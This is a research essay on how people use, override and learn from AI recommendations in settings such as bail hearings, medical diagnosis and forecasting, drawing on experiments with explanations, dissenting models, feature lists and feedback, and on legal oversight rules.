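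People who decided within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than twenty. But people probably spent longer on difficult cases, so this doesn't show that careful reading made their decisions worse. Spillner and colleagues also recruited participants online. A judge deciding whether someone goes free has more reason to check than they did, though she may have far less time for each case than she would like.

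Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied the effort needed to check an AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people across five experiments to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, since following a marked path takes less effort than solving a large maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. These results suggest that overreliance depends partly on whether checking is worth the effort, not only on how persuasive an explanation is.

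Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the answer. Readers can often verify an LSAT answer from its explanation, because they can compare each step with the text of the question. A feature attribution usually doesn't let a judge verify a bail prediction. She can confirm that the defendant missed two hearings, but she can't tell from the file whether he will miss the next one.

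But easy checking does not seem to be enough. Readers could check both the experts' and the language model's explanations of the LSAT questions against the same text, yet the experts' explanations raised accuracy by only 7 points over the AI's answer alone, while the language model's raised it by 24. Participants rated the language model's explanations as clearer, which may have made them easier to check. But clear writing can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it apparently did for the evaluators in the innovation challenge.

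## When and in what form should a person who disagrees get an explanation?

Many experiments so far have given people a recommendation and an argument for it at the same time. A court could instead have the judge decide first, withhold the explanation until she disagrees or asks for it, or replace the argument with something that makes the model's answer easier to question. Some of these designs take more time than a busy courtroom has.

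### Before or after the person's own judgment

A judge who reads "36%, release" before she opens the file may anchor on it, giving it too much weight because she saw it first. If she writes down her own estimate before seeing the model's, she can't anchor on the model's, but she may become attached to her own.

There is evidence for both problems. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier comparisons. People who saw an AI's answer first decided faster and felt more confident, but they anchored on it more often. People who decided first followed fewer wrong recommendations, but radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate. In another experiment, the order made no significant difference to accuracy.

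Researchers often have participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, to see whether it changes their minds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Twenty had people decide in several steps, and twenty used novices. Explanations and other measures improved people's reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Unlike most of these participants, a judge who finds a risk score at the front of a file sees it before forming her own view, so the experiments may understate how much she will anchor on it.

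To explain only the predictions a person disagrees with, a system needs her answer first. Limiting explanations this way gives her less to read and puts them where checking is most likely to help. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the AI was probably wrong far more often when it disagreed with the person than when it agreed. But if people and the AI made mistakes independently, about a third of the AI's errors came in cases where the person had made the same mistake and so would not have seen an explanation.

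Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to stop people from accepting a recommendation too quickly. Participants either decided alone before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds, waited 30 seconds for the answer, or saw it only if they asked. The designs reduced overreliance but, as Kornowicz (2024) notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, they did not improve performance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation at once. So people must also have rejected more correct recommendations, or replaced wrong ones with other wrong answers.

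Le and colleagues note that cognitive forcing also takes more time and reduces trust. Bail hearings in the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied lasted less than five minutes, so a 30-second wait would take up at least a tenth of the hearing.

### Only on request

In Chen's proposal, the judge gets an explanation of a possible mistake only if she asks for one. This saves her time, but it helps only if she asks when she needs to.

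The Smith School of Business's *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students played hosts on a site like Airbnb. Each student set a nightly price, received a different price from a human or AI adviser, and could ask for an explanation before settling on a final price. Every recommendation would have raised the student's expected revenue, including those to charge less. For example, a flat that rents half the time at $150 a night earns $75 a night on average, but it would earn $96 if it rented 80% of the time at $120.

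In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues found that students were significantly less likely to accept a recommendation to lower their price than one to raise it, though the gap was smaller when the adviser was an AI. Only half asked for an explanation of a price they had not expected, and they asked an AI less often than a human. Many of those who asked kept their original price. The researchers conclude that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice.

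The researchers suggest that people may regard an AI as good with data but doubt that they would understand its explanation. A host who is sure of her price also has little reason to ask. Explanations given only on request may therefore miss people who are confident but wrong. The experiment can't show what an explanation would have done for students who didn't want one, because those who asked may have been more open to changing their minds. The students also had less at stake than a judge would, and greater responsibility might make a judge either more curious or more certain.

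### Telling people what the model has not seen

A person who disagrees with a model's prediction may gain more from learning what information the model lacked than from the usual explanation of how it used its inputs.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people combine their own forecasts with an algorithm's. They expected people to take a weighted average and to use much the same weight every time:

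final forecast = w × m + (1 − w) × h

Here m is the algorithm's forecast, h is the person's own, and w is the weight on m. They call this naive advice weighting because w stays constant whether or not the person has valuable private information.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 coats and 100 hats, and the manager expects 140 of each. She expects more coats because winter is coming, but the prediction already accounts for the season. She expects more hats because a famous singer wore one on television last night, which isn't in the algorithm's data. If she gives equal weight to both forecasts, she will order 120 of each. If she is right about the singer and the algorithm's adjustment for the season is correct, she should order 100 coats and 140 hats instead.

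No constant weight can get both orders right. Suppose her forecast is h = m + u + e, where u is the true effect of her private information and e is her error in judging things the algorithm already knows. The best forecast is m + u, and a weighted average misses it by:

(1 − w) × e − w × u

For the coats, u is 0 and e is 40, so with equal weights she orders 20 too many. For the hats, u is 40 and e is 0, so she orders 20 too few. Giving the algorithm more weight makes the error on coats smaller and the error on hats larger.

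Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, prediction error fell by 25% when the researchers told people which features the algorithm used. People can be told this even if the algorithm is a black box.

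A feature list helps a person see which of her reasons the model leaves out. The shop manager would see "season" on the list and realise that the approach of winter is no reason to raise the forecast. Because "television appearances" is missing, she would know that the singer might be a reason to raise it. A chart of attributions could show her how much the season contributed, but it has no bar for the singer, and a reader can easily overlook its absence.

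In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to use only their private information when deciding how far to deviate. Error fell by 34%. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) had proposed a similar change in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. A company asks a person how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for the person's own forecast. They prove in simplified models that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. In the notation above, the company asks for u and so avoids e, though the person's estimate of u will have its own errors.

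The same question would be useful to the judge who jailed the defendant with the out-of-state address. The outcome model already uses the address, so it isn't private information. She might still believe the model gives it the wrong weight, perhaps because judges had already jailed the riskiest out-of-state defendants. That argument applies to every such defendant, so she should make it to whoever maintains the model. If the defendant told her at the hearing that he didn't intend to come back, she has information specific to his case.

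A list of features can mislead a person who disagrees with the prediction. A model may have "missed hearing" on its list without any record of why the defendant missed it. The man in Harris County, for example, said he had been in custody elsewhere. His explanation is private information even though the missed hearing is on the list. The list should therefore describe what the data contain, such as "number of missed hearings, without reasons".

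A prediction may also indirectly reflect information the model wasn't given. If a model has no employment data but uses age and past charges, its prediction already reflects part of what employment would reveal, so a judge who adds the full effect of a job loss counts some of it twice. Radiologists make this kind of mistake, according to the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two.

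Balakrishnan and colleagues' result is still among the more useful ones for a court. A list of features takes almost no effort to produce, can be read in seconds and doesn't depend on a disputed attribution method. The evidence comes from people forecasting demand online, so a court would need to test whether judges use the list as well as those participants did.

### Arguments against the recommendation

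A judge who knows what the model used may still find an explanation that favors release persuasive, because she sees only one side. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, compare this to a trial with one lawyer. They propose finding a second model that gives a different answer for the same case and showing its explanation too.

In the study, 178 people decided whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same model's answers, which were wrong for eight of the reviews. One group saw only these answers, and another also saw highlighted words that supported them. A third group saw the answers and supporting words, plus the opposite answer from another model with its own highlighted words. The last group saw highlighted words for and against each answer, all from the original model.

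People who saw the dissenting model followed significantly fewer wrong answers than those who saw a single explanation (p < 0.001). They also followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw both kinds of words from one model (p = 0.009), so having more to read doesn't explain the whole effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Reingold and colleagues take the stable accuracy as a sign that dissent did more than make people distrust the model. That inference is weak because the model was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. If dissent made people reject an extra 10% of the model's answers, right or wrong, they would lose 1.2 correct answers and gain 0.8, so their accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. An experiment with about 45 people in each group could easily have missed a drop that small. Participants who saw the dissenting model did report the least trust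 in the AI.

No group saw the second model's answer without its explanation either. People may have reacted to learning that another model disagreed and paid little attention to the highlighted words. If so, a court could get the same benefit from one short line on the screen reporting the disagreement, and save the judge the time of reading two explanations.

The two models gave different answers for only 10% of the test reviews, so Reingold and colleagues developed ways to make models disagree. One is to train another model with extra emphasis on the first model's mistakes. Another is to keep retraining a network on a single case until its answer changes. This worked for roughly 80% of the test reviews, and the network remained about 88% accurate.

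When two models trained in the ordinary way disagree about a defendant, that is a sign that the case is uncertain, but a judge learns very little from a dissenting model if a program can produce one for almost any defendant. The dissenting argument may still draw her attention to something in the file, but a court that uses dissent produced this way should tell her so.

### Evidence without a recommendation

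Tim Miller, a co-author of *Towards the New XAI*, would drop the recommendation altogether. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes what he calls evaluative AI. The system helps to rule out unlikely options, the person chooses which of the remaining ones to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each one chosen. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what in the patient's record supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then do the same for heart failure.

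Le and colleagues built a version of this. They measured how strongly each feature supports an option by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the option is correct) / P(feature, if it is not) ]

Suppose 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of other houses. A fireplace is then three times as likely in an expensive house, so its weight of evidence for "expensive" is log 3, which is positive. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one that is rarer in expensive houses has a negative weight.

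In one study, 302 people judged whether each of twelve American houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence with the answer hidden, and a third saw evidence about all three price levels but no answer.

| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence only, AI's answer hidden | Evidence for all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
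| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence for all three levels gave the best error score, which also accounts for their confidence, and took no more time. People who saw evidence for an unnamed answer often ignored it. Their written comments in a follow-up study show that they relied on the features of the house instead, probably because it was hard to tell which answer the evidence supported.

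The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favours designs that make people follow it less. Participants who saw evidence for every price level agreed with 21 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers than those who saw a recommendation, and with 7 points fewer of its right ones. If these rates held for a better AI, the recommendation would lead to more correct answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. That threshold assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. With three price levels, some people will have picked the other wrong one, so the true threshold is lower.

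Hiding the recommendation also doesn't protect people from bad evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone in the follow-up study who saw the evidence for all price levels chose "medium".

Kornowicz tested the idea with 375 people in Germany, who estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. He offered a bonus of up to £6 to make each estimate matter. The AI was a logistic regression, and the evidence for and against came from SHAP values. In the group closest to Miller's proposal, participants had to press a button to see the evidence on each side.

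| Help | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.250, and the AI scored 0.178. The differences in error between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the last row isn't proof that evidence on request is harmful. But the experiment gives no sign that it helps, and people who could request evidence took about a quarter longer than those without AI. Only 57 of the 91 participants with buttons opened both sides for all four people.

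The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both Kornowicz's data and Le and colleagues', people who saw only evidence had a slightly lower error score than those who also saw a recommendation. The new groups in Kornowicz's study seem to weaken Miller's position, because people who saw only a recommendation did at least as well and took 15 seconds less per estimate. However, four estimates per person is a small sample, and neither study included people with professional experience of the task.

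When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the listed characteristics on average, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6. Miller wants to support people's own reasoning, but a ready-made list of pros and cons may replace some of it.

A system could also narrow the options, as Miller proposes, without showing the lists. Kornowicz cites work by Cresswell and colleagues (2024) in which people classified images more accurately when an AI showed them the set of most likely answers. Such a set could suit a doctor choosing among many diagnoses, but a judge who can only jail or release someone would learn little from a set that contains both options.

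### Discussion with the model

Shuai Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, designed a system that can respond when a judge says a piece of evidence is wrong, which a list of evidence can't do. A person and an AI each give an opinion on every aspect of a case, such as a university applicant's grades and test scores. They then discuss the aspects they disagree on, and either can revise their opinion. A language model conducts the conversation, while a separate predictive model supplies the AI's assessments.

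Ma and colleagues tested this on graduate admissions and found that participants relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than people given a conventional recommendation with an explanation. The design suits disagreement especially well because it identifies the difference before anyone argues about it. If the judge's assessment matches the outcome model's on a defendant's missed hearings but not on his address, the discussion can be limited to the address.

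It takes time and effort, because a person has to state a view on each aspect and then defend or change it. That is hard to imagine for every defendant at a crowded bail hearing but feasible for a few difficult cases a week. An AI that can revise its prediction will improve it by taking account of the judge's private information, but if it also changes its prediction in response to confident arguments, it will drop correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Language models also write persuasively, so the judge may change her own view when she shouldn't.

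### Recommending only where the person is unsure

All these designs try to improve what happens after a disagreement. A system could also avoid unhelpful disagreements by giving no recommendation when the person is likely to do well alone. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports that Noti and Chen found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get, and that withholding it in the right cases could make people's predictions more accurate.

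McLaughlin and Spiess tested a related idea, in which the algorithm may still give a recommendation every time but is designed to help in the cases where the person is unsure. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. They could see the role each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm had only the personality type. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications, so participants needed help only with the last two roles.

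Suppose five applicants share a personality type. Three are good engineers and two are bad salespeople. An algorithm designed to be right as often as possible recommends hiring all five, since most of them are good. A participant who follows it hires the two bad salespeople. An algorithm that ignores the engineers recommends hiring none. The participant knows the engineers are good, so she overrules it for them and follows it for the salespeople, and she gets all five right.

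In the experiment, participants did best with an algorithm that assumed people would follow it only when they were unsure. They did better than both people without help and the most accurate algorithm alone. They also had a good explanation of how their algorithm worked. The screen listed its recommendation for each personality type and, much as a feature list would, reminded them that they knew the applicant's role and the algorithm did not.

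The approach depends on people overruling the algorithm when they should. A tired manager who followed every recommendation would reject three good engineers. The approach would also be hard to defend in court, where a defendant could reasonably object to an algorithm recommending jail when its designers expect the judge to ignore it. Giving no recommendation avoids that problem, but the designers must still know when a judge is likely to be right on her own. In the hiring experiment, the designers set those conditions themselves. In court, they would have to estimate them from the judge's record, which is often too short and lacks outcomes for the people she jailed.

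Agarwal and colleagues recommend in their abstract that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's information with their own correctly, cases should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with AI help. Courts can't easily follow that advice where the law requires a judge to make the decision.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges apply the law, assist with asylum claims or assess whether people can repay loans. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

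The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a design for them. A developer could try to comply by supplying a feature list, a chart of attributions, or evidence for each option. Given the experiments above, supplying a chart does not show that overseers can interpret the output correctly, so the developer should test whether they can.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in courts, asylum and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

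Article 14 lets people override a system without saying why. But under New Jersey's bail reform law, which took effect in 2017, a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation in the defendant's risk assessment must explain why in the document that authorises the release.

A lawyer can use such a record to challenge the stated reason, and a higher court can check whether the law allows that reason. Clerks can look for errors in the data, for example when judges keep writing that a missed hearing on file never happened. If many judges cite a fact that the model lacks, its developers can consider adding it. Researchers can compare the reasons with what defendants later did, though the reason a judge sincerely gives may not be the one that led to the decision.

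That comparison also needs reasons from judges who followed the recommendation. If judges explain only their deviations and often cite a relative's promise, nobody knows in how many other cases a relative made the same promise and the judge followed the recommendation anyway. A court could ask for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where judges followed the model. This would also reduce the incentive to follow a recommendation just to avoid paperwork.

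The court should record the judge's reason for disagreeing with the prediction before it shows her any explanation. Otherwise she can borrow the explanation's wording, and readers of the record can't tell what she had noticed herself.

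## Does feedback on a person's own past decisions improve later ones?

A court that keeps records of its judges' decisions can use them to give feedback. Suppose the judge who distrusts out-of-state addresses has decided 600 bail cases. The court could give her three kinds of information:

- Outcome feedback is how a case turned out. For example, a man she released last month came back to court.
- Task information is how features relate to outcomes. For example, an out-of-state address raises the risk of a missed court date by one percentage point.
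- Cognitive information is how she has been weighing the features. For example, she usually adds 16 points for such an address.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive feedback" for the last two and for measures of how well a person's judgments match the task. A model's prediction of what a person would decide is a form of cognitive information.

### Which kind of feedback helped

Outcome feedback is the most natural kind, but it is hard to learn from because the judge would have to remember hundreds of cases to work out how much an address matters. Adelman (1981) found that people did better with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback when the content of a task gave them no clue to how it worked, even if the outcomes were perfectly predictable.

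In 1989, William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed the research on cognitive feedback and concluded that task information seemed to be the part that worked. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992) with 133 undergraduates, who predicted how many games baseball teams would win and repeated the task a week later. Before the second round, one group got task information, another got cognitive information, a third got both, and a fourth got both plus information about how the two were related. A fifth group got no feedback.

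All three groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Students who learned only about their own weighting did no better than that group, and adding this information to task information brought no further improvement. The groups did not differ in how understandable and helpful they rated the feedback, so a court could not find out which kind works by asking judges which kind they prefer.

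*Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) reports the same result in a larger experiment with 323 undergraduates. The format of the feedback (numbers or graphs) and its level of detail made little difference.

In *To thy own self be true*, Youmans and Stone (2005) asked participants to judge the incomes of people who had answered a large American survey. Cognitive information had little effect alone, but participants who got it together with task information improved more than any other group, possibly because people can correct their weights more easily if they know both the right weights and their own. But Balzer and colleagues gave students the same combination and didn't find this benefit, so it may depend on the task.

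Information about the task was also the most effective feedback in Karelaia and Hogarth's (2007) *Determinants of linear judgment*, which pooled about five decades of research on how people combine several features into one judgment. People performed about equally well in laboratory and field studies, but the two kinds of study differed in how many features people had to consider and how much those features overlapped.

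A bail judge's situation differs from the students' in other ways too. The researchers could tell the students exactly how each statistic related to a team's wins, but a court's task information may be wrong because no one knows how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. The judge also has years of habit and may have private information about a defendant.

### Better weights and greater consistency

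A formula that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, the lens model equation, shows how feedback could improve a person's accuracy:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well a linear model of the features predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ is how well another linear model predicts her estimates, which measures her consistency. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, so it is high if her weights are about right. C is the correlation between the parts the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, she has useful private information.

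Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, her Rₛ is 0.7 and her G is 0.8. Her accuracy r would then be:

| | No private information (C = 0) | Useful private information (C = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Correct weights, same consistency | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Same weights, perfect consistency | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Correct weights, perfect consistency | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the first column, a judge who always followed the model's prediction of her decision would become more accurate without learning anything about defendants. In the second column, she would become slightly less accurate because she could no longer use what she knows beyond the file. Whether following the prediction helps therefore depends on how much of her inconsistency is noise.

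Task information can also make people more consistent. In Youmans and Stone's experiment, it improved accuracy mainly because participants' judgments became less spread out and they applied their own rules more consistently.

### A trial in Chilean family courts

In *Information Frictions and Court Performance*, Carrillo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in working courts that gave court managers performance feedback. These managers run a court's daily operations, including its hearing schedule, and supervise 40 to 60 staff each, but they do not decide cases. The feedback did not explain judges' deviations from a model's predictions.

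Since 2018, managers had been able to look up their court's performance on an online platform, but over about a year the median manager logged in only six times and more than a third never logged in. In a survey, 31% of family court managers misremembered their court's recent clearance rate (cases resolved divided by new cases) by more than 25%.

The trial ran from late January to June 2021 in 49 family courts, which the researchers randomly assigned to six groups of seven to nine. Two groups kept the old homepage, a dense table of figures. Two got a simplified dashboard, and two got the same dashboard plus a pop-up that compared the court with a similar one and showed its best indicator and its two worst. In each pair, one group also got emails encouraging managers to use the platform.

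The estimated effects, in standard deviations of each indicator, were:

| Indicator | Emails | Simplified dashboard | Dashboard with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions signed within three working days | +0.05 | +0.10* | +0.10* |
| Hearings scheduled within 70 days | −0.04 | +0.25* | +0.01 |
| Hearings held when first scheduled | −0.37* | −0.26* | −0.38* |
| Clearance rate | +0.20 | +0.36* | +0.13 |
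| Pending cases less than two years old | +0.08* | +0.03 | 0.00 |

An asterisk means p < 0.05 before correction for the number of tests. After correction, only the simplified dashboard's effect on the clearance rate remained significant (p = 0.045). The abstract reports that effect as about one standard deviation, but the main analysis gives 0.36 standard deviations.

All three interventions reduced the share of hearings held when first scheduled. Carrillo and colleagues think managers scheduled more hearings, so the courts had to move some of them, but they had no data to check this. They also report that faster work did not make decisions worse, citing as evidence that cases ended in much the same ways as before, for example in a judgment or a settlement. They could not get data on appeals, so they can't tell whether the judgments were as sound.

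The dashboards did not noticeably increase how often managers logged in. The most likely explanation is that managers who did log in understood the figures better. This is encouraging for simple feedback, but a manager who sees that hearings are late knows which way to improve, whereas a judge who sees that she jails 30% of defendants can't tell from that figure whether to jail more or fewer.

The World Bank's evaluation group, DIME, uses the Chilean trial to illustrate the third stage of Chen's proposal, in which AI coaches judges and gives them explanations. But the dashboard in the trial reported a court's counts and rates. It did not predict any judge's decision or explain why a decision might be a mistake.

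### Has anyone tested the predicted self?

There seems to be no published trial in which judges, doctors or loan officers saw a model's prediction of their own decisions, or got a warning that a decision was inconsistent with their earlier ones. DIME describes a tool that would use a judge's written decisions to estimate how she would decide a similar case, and would give her personal feedback on how her behaviour changes over time. It says the tool is still in development and reports no results from judges who have used it.

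The closest experiments are about bias in ratings. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) found that participants saw more bias in the decisions of algorithms trained on their decisions than in their own decisions. They were also more likely to correct a decision for bias if they thought an algorithm had made it. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, participants also saw more bias in their own ratings when researchers falsely told them that an algorithm had produced them. A cash bonus for judging bias accurately did not remove the effect.

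These results suggest that a court could show a judge a year of her policy model's predictions and ask her what is wrong with them, whereas Chen proposes using the model to predict the case in front of her. She might notice harshness toward people from out of state more readily in the model's predictions than in her own decisions. But participants in the experiments were asked to look for bias. The experiments don't show that a busy judge would find it unprompted, or that her next decisions would change.

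### Why people may not learn from deviating

A doctor who often overrides a model might be expected to find out eventually whether she should. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*, show with a mathematical model why she may not. Their model works as follows:

1. A machine recommends whether to do something, such as a biopsy, and a doctor makes the final decision.
2. She is unsure whether the machine's recommendations are better than her own judgment.
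3. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for this patient and does not experiment to learn about the machine.
4. If she orders the biopsy, she sees the result and changes her opinion of the machine.
5. If she doesn't, she sees no result and her opinion stays the same.
6. Her opinion of the machine then affects whether she overrides it with the next patient.

De Véricourt and Gurkan track her opinion with Bayes' rule, using the logarithm of the odds that the machine is better:

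new log odds = old log odds + log [ P(result, if the machine is better) / P(result, if it is not) ]

Suppose the doctor starts with a 50% belief that the machine is better. When it recommends a biopsy and she disagrees, the tumour is malignant 60% of the time if the machine is better and 20% if it isn't. If she orders the biopsy anyway, her belief should rise to 75% if the tumour is malignant and fall to 33% if it is benign. But if she trusts her own judgment and skips the biopsy, she doesn't find out which it was, so her belief stays at 50%, even after a hundred such patients of whom 60 had cancer.

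In this model, the doctor can keep overriding a better machine because her own decisions keep her from seeing the evidence. A dislike of algorithms, which people often blame for persistent overriding, isn't necessary. The model doesn't show how often this happens. A real doctor will also hear about some of the cancers later, when the patients become ill.

A bail judge has the same problem with the people she detains, because she sees outcomes only for those she releases. She can therefore learn that a release was too lenient but not that a detention was too harsh, so she may become stricter over time even if she was already too strict.

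More feedback on her own cases can't fix this, but the outcomes of cases decided by more lenient judges can help. Those outcomes are task information, and they cover far more cases than she could decide herself.

### What experiments with a single session miss

Most experiments on explanations end before participants could learn much. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session and no practice, and it did not tell participants how the cases turned out. The median number of cases was 30. Only ten studies gave any group feedback on outcomes, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

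Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without outcome feedback. They used the same measure as before, Hedges' g, for the difference between people with AI help and the better of people alone and AI alone:

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

This could explain why explanations made no difference on average. Someone who sees both an explanation and the right answer can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong recommendations. Without the right answers, she can judge each explanation only by how convincing it seems.

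The evidence for this is limited. Only 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the 95% interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, and researchers may be more likely to provide it in tasks that are easy to learn. Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

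Repeated use can also make people worse. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They define four effects, each measured at the same point in time:

- global effect = always had help − never had help
- immediate effect = help for the first time − never had help
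- habituation effect = always had help − help for the first time
- skilling effect = had help until now, then lost it − never had help

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose doctors who have never used an algorithm make 70 correct diagnoses out of 100. Those using one for the first time make 74, those who have used it for six months make 71, and those who have just lost it after six months make 67. The immediate effect is +4, the habituation effect is −3 and the global effect is +1. The skilling effect is −3, so the doctors have become worse at working alone. An experiment with a single session would measure only the immediate effect, about +4.

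For feedback meant to teach, the skilling effect is the most important of the four effects. If a judge has learned from her predicted self, her decisions should stay better after the court stops showing it to her. If they return to what they were, the feedback helped only while she had it.

A common design randomly shows the algorithm's output for some of a person's cases and hides it for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if habits from one kind of case carry over to the other. For example, a judge who has seen predictions of her own decisions may remember their pattern when she decides cases without them. They recommend assigning the tool by person instead of by case, so that some people always have it, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Their evidence comes from mathematical analysis and simulations. The design also needs many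 decision-makers, which a small court doesn't have.

### Consistency with past mistakes

The most obvious objection to a predicted self is that it may teach a judge to repeat her errors. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms that learn what people want from their behaviour will fail to reflect their real preferences if psychological biases affect that behaviour.

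Chen's reply is that the model leaves out extraneous factors such as race and the weather. But an omitted factor can still act through the features that remain, and a simple model shows how strongly. Suppose a judge's probability of refusing asylum is:

a + b × X + c × W

X is 1 for applicants of one nationality and 0 for those of another, and W is 1 for applicants of a race she treats more harshly. A model that sees only X will give nationality this weight:

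b + c × (share with W = 1 when X = 1 − share with W = 1 when X = 0)

If b is 0.10, c is 0.20 and the two shares are 90% and 10%, the weight is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.26. More than half of the apparent effect of nationality is due to race. The judge would see a prediction that doesn't use race as an input but still reflects most of her bias.

The reply works better for the weather. If hot days are equally common for both nationalities, the difference between the shares is zero and heat doesn't affect the weight on nationality. But heat still affects the predictions. If it raises the judge's probability of refusal by 0.10 and half of her past hearings took place on hot days, every prediction will include an extra 0.05. A judge who follows the model on a cool day will therefore be slightly harsher than she would have been without it.

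A developer could deal with both problems by including race and heat when training the model, then setting them to the same values for every new case. In the example, the weight on nationality would fall back to 0.10. This method can only remove the influence of extraneous factors that the court recorded, and someone has to decide which values are neutral.

It also doesn't correct a mistaken weight on a relevant feature. The bail judge's 16 points for an out-of-state address would remain in the predictions of her decisions, because where a defendant lives can legitimately bear on whether he will return. If she follows the predictions and the developer later retrains the model on her new decisions, she will also appear more consistent about addresses than she ever was. Training only on decisions she made before seeing any predictions would prevent this, but the model would become outdated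 when the law changes or she changes her mind.

A court can find and correct consistent mistakes more easily than noise. If the judge adds 16 points in every case, one correction applies to all of them. The court could show her the 16 points beside the one point that the outcomes support, as in the combination that worked best for Youmans and Stone. It would also have to tell her that the one-point figure comes only from defendants whom judges chose to release.
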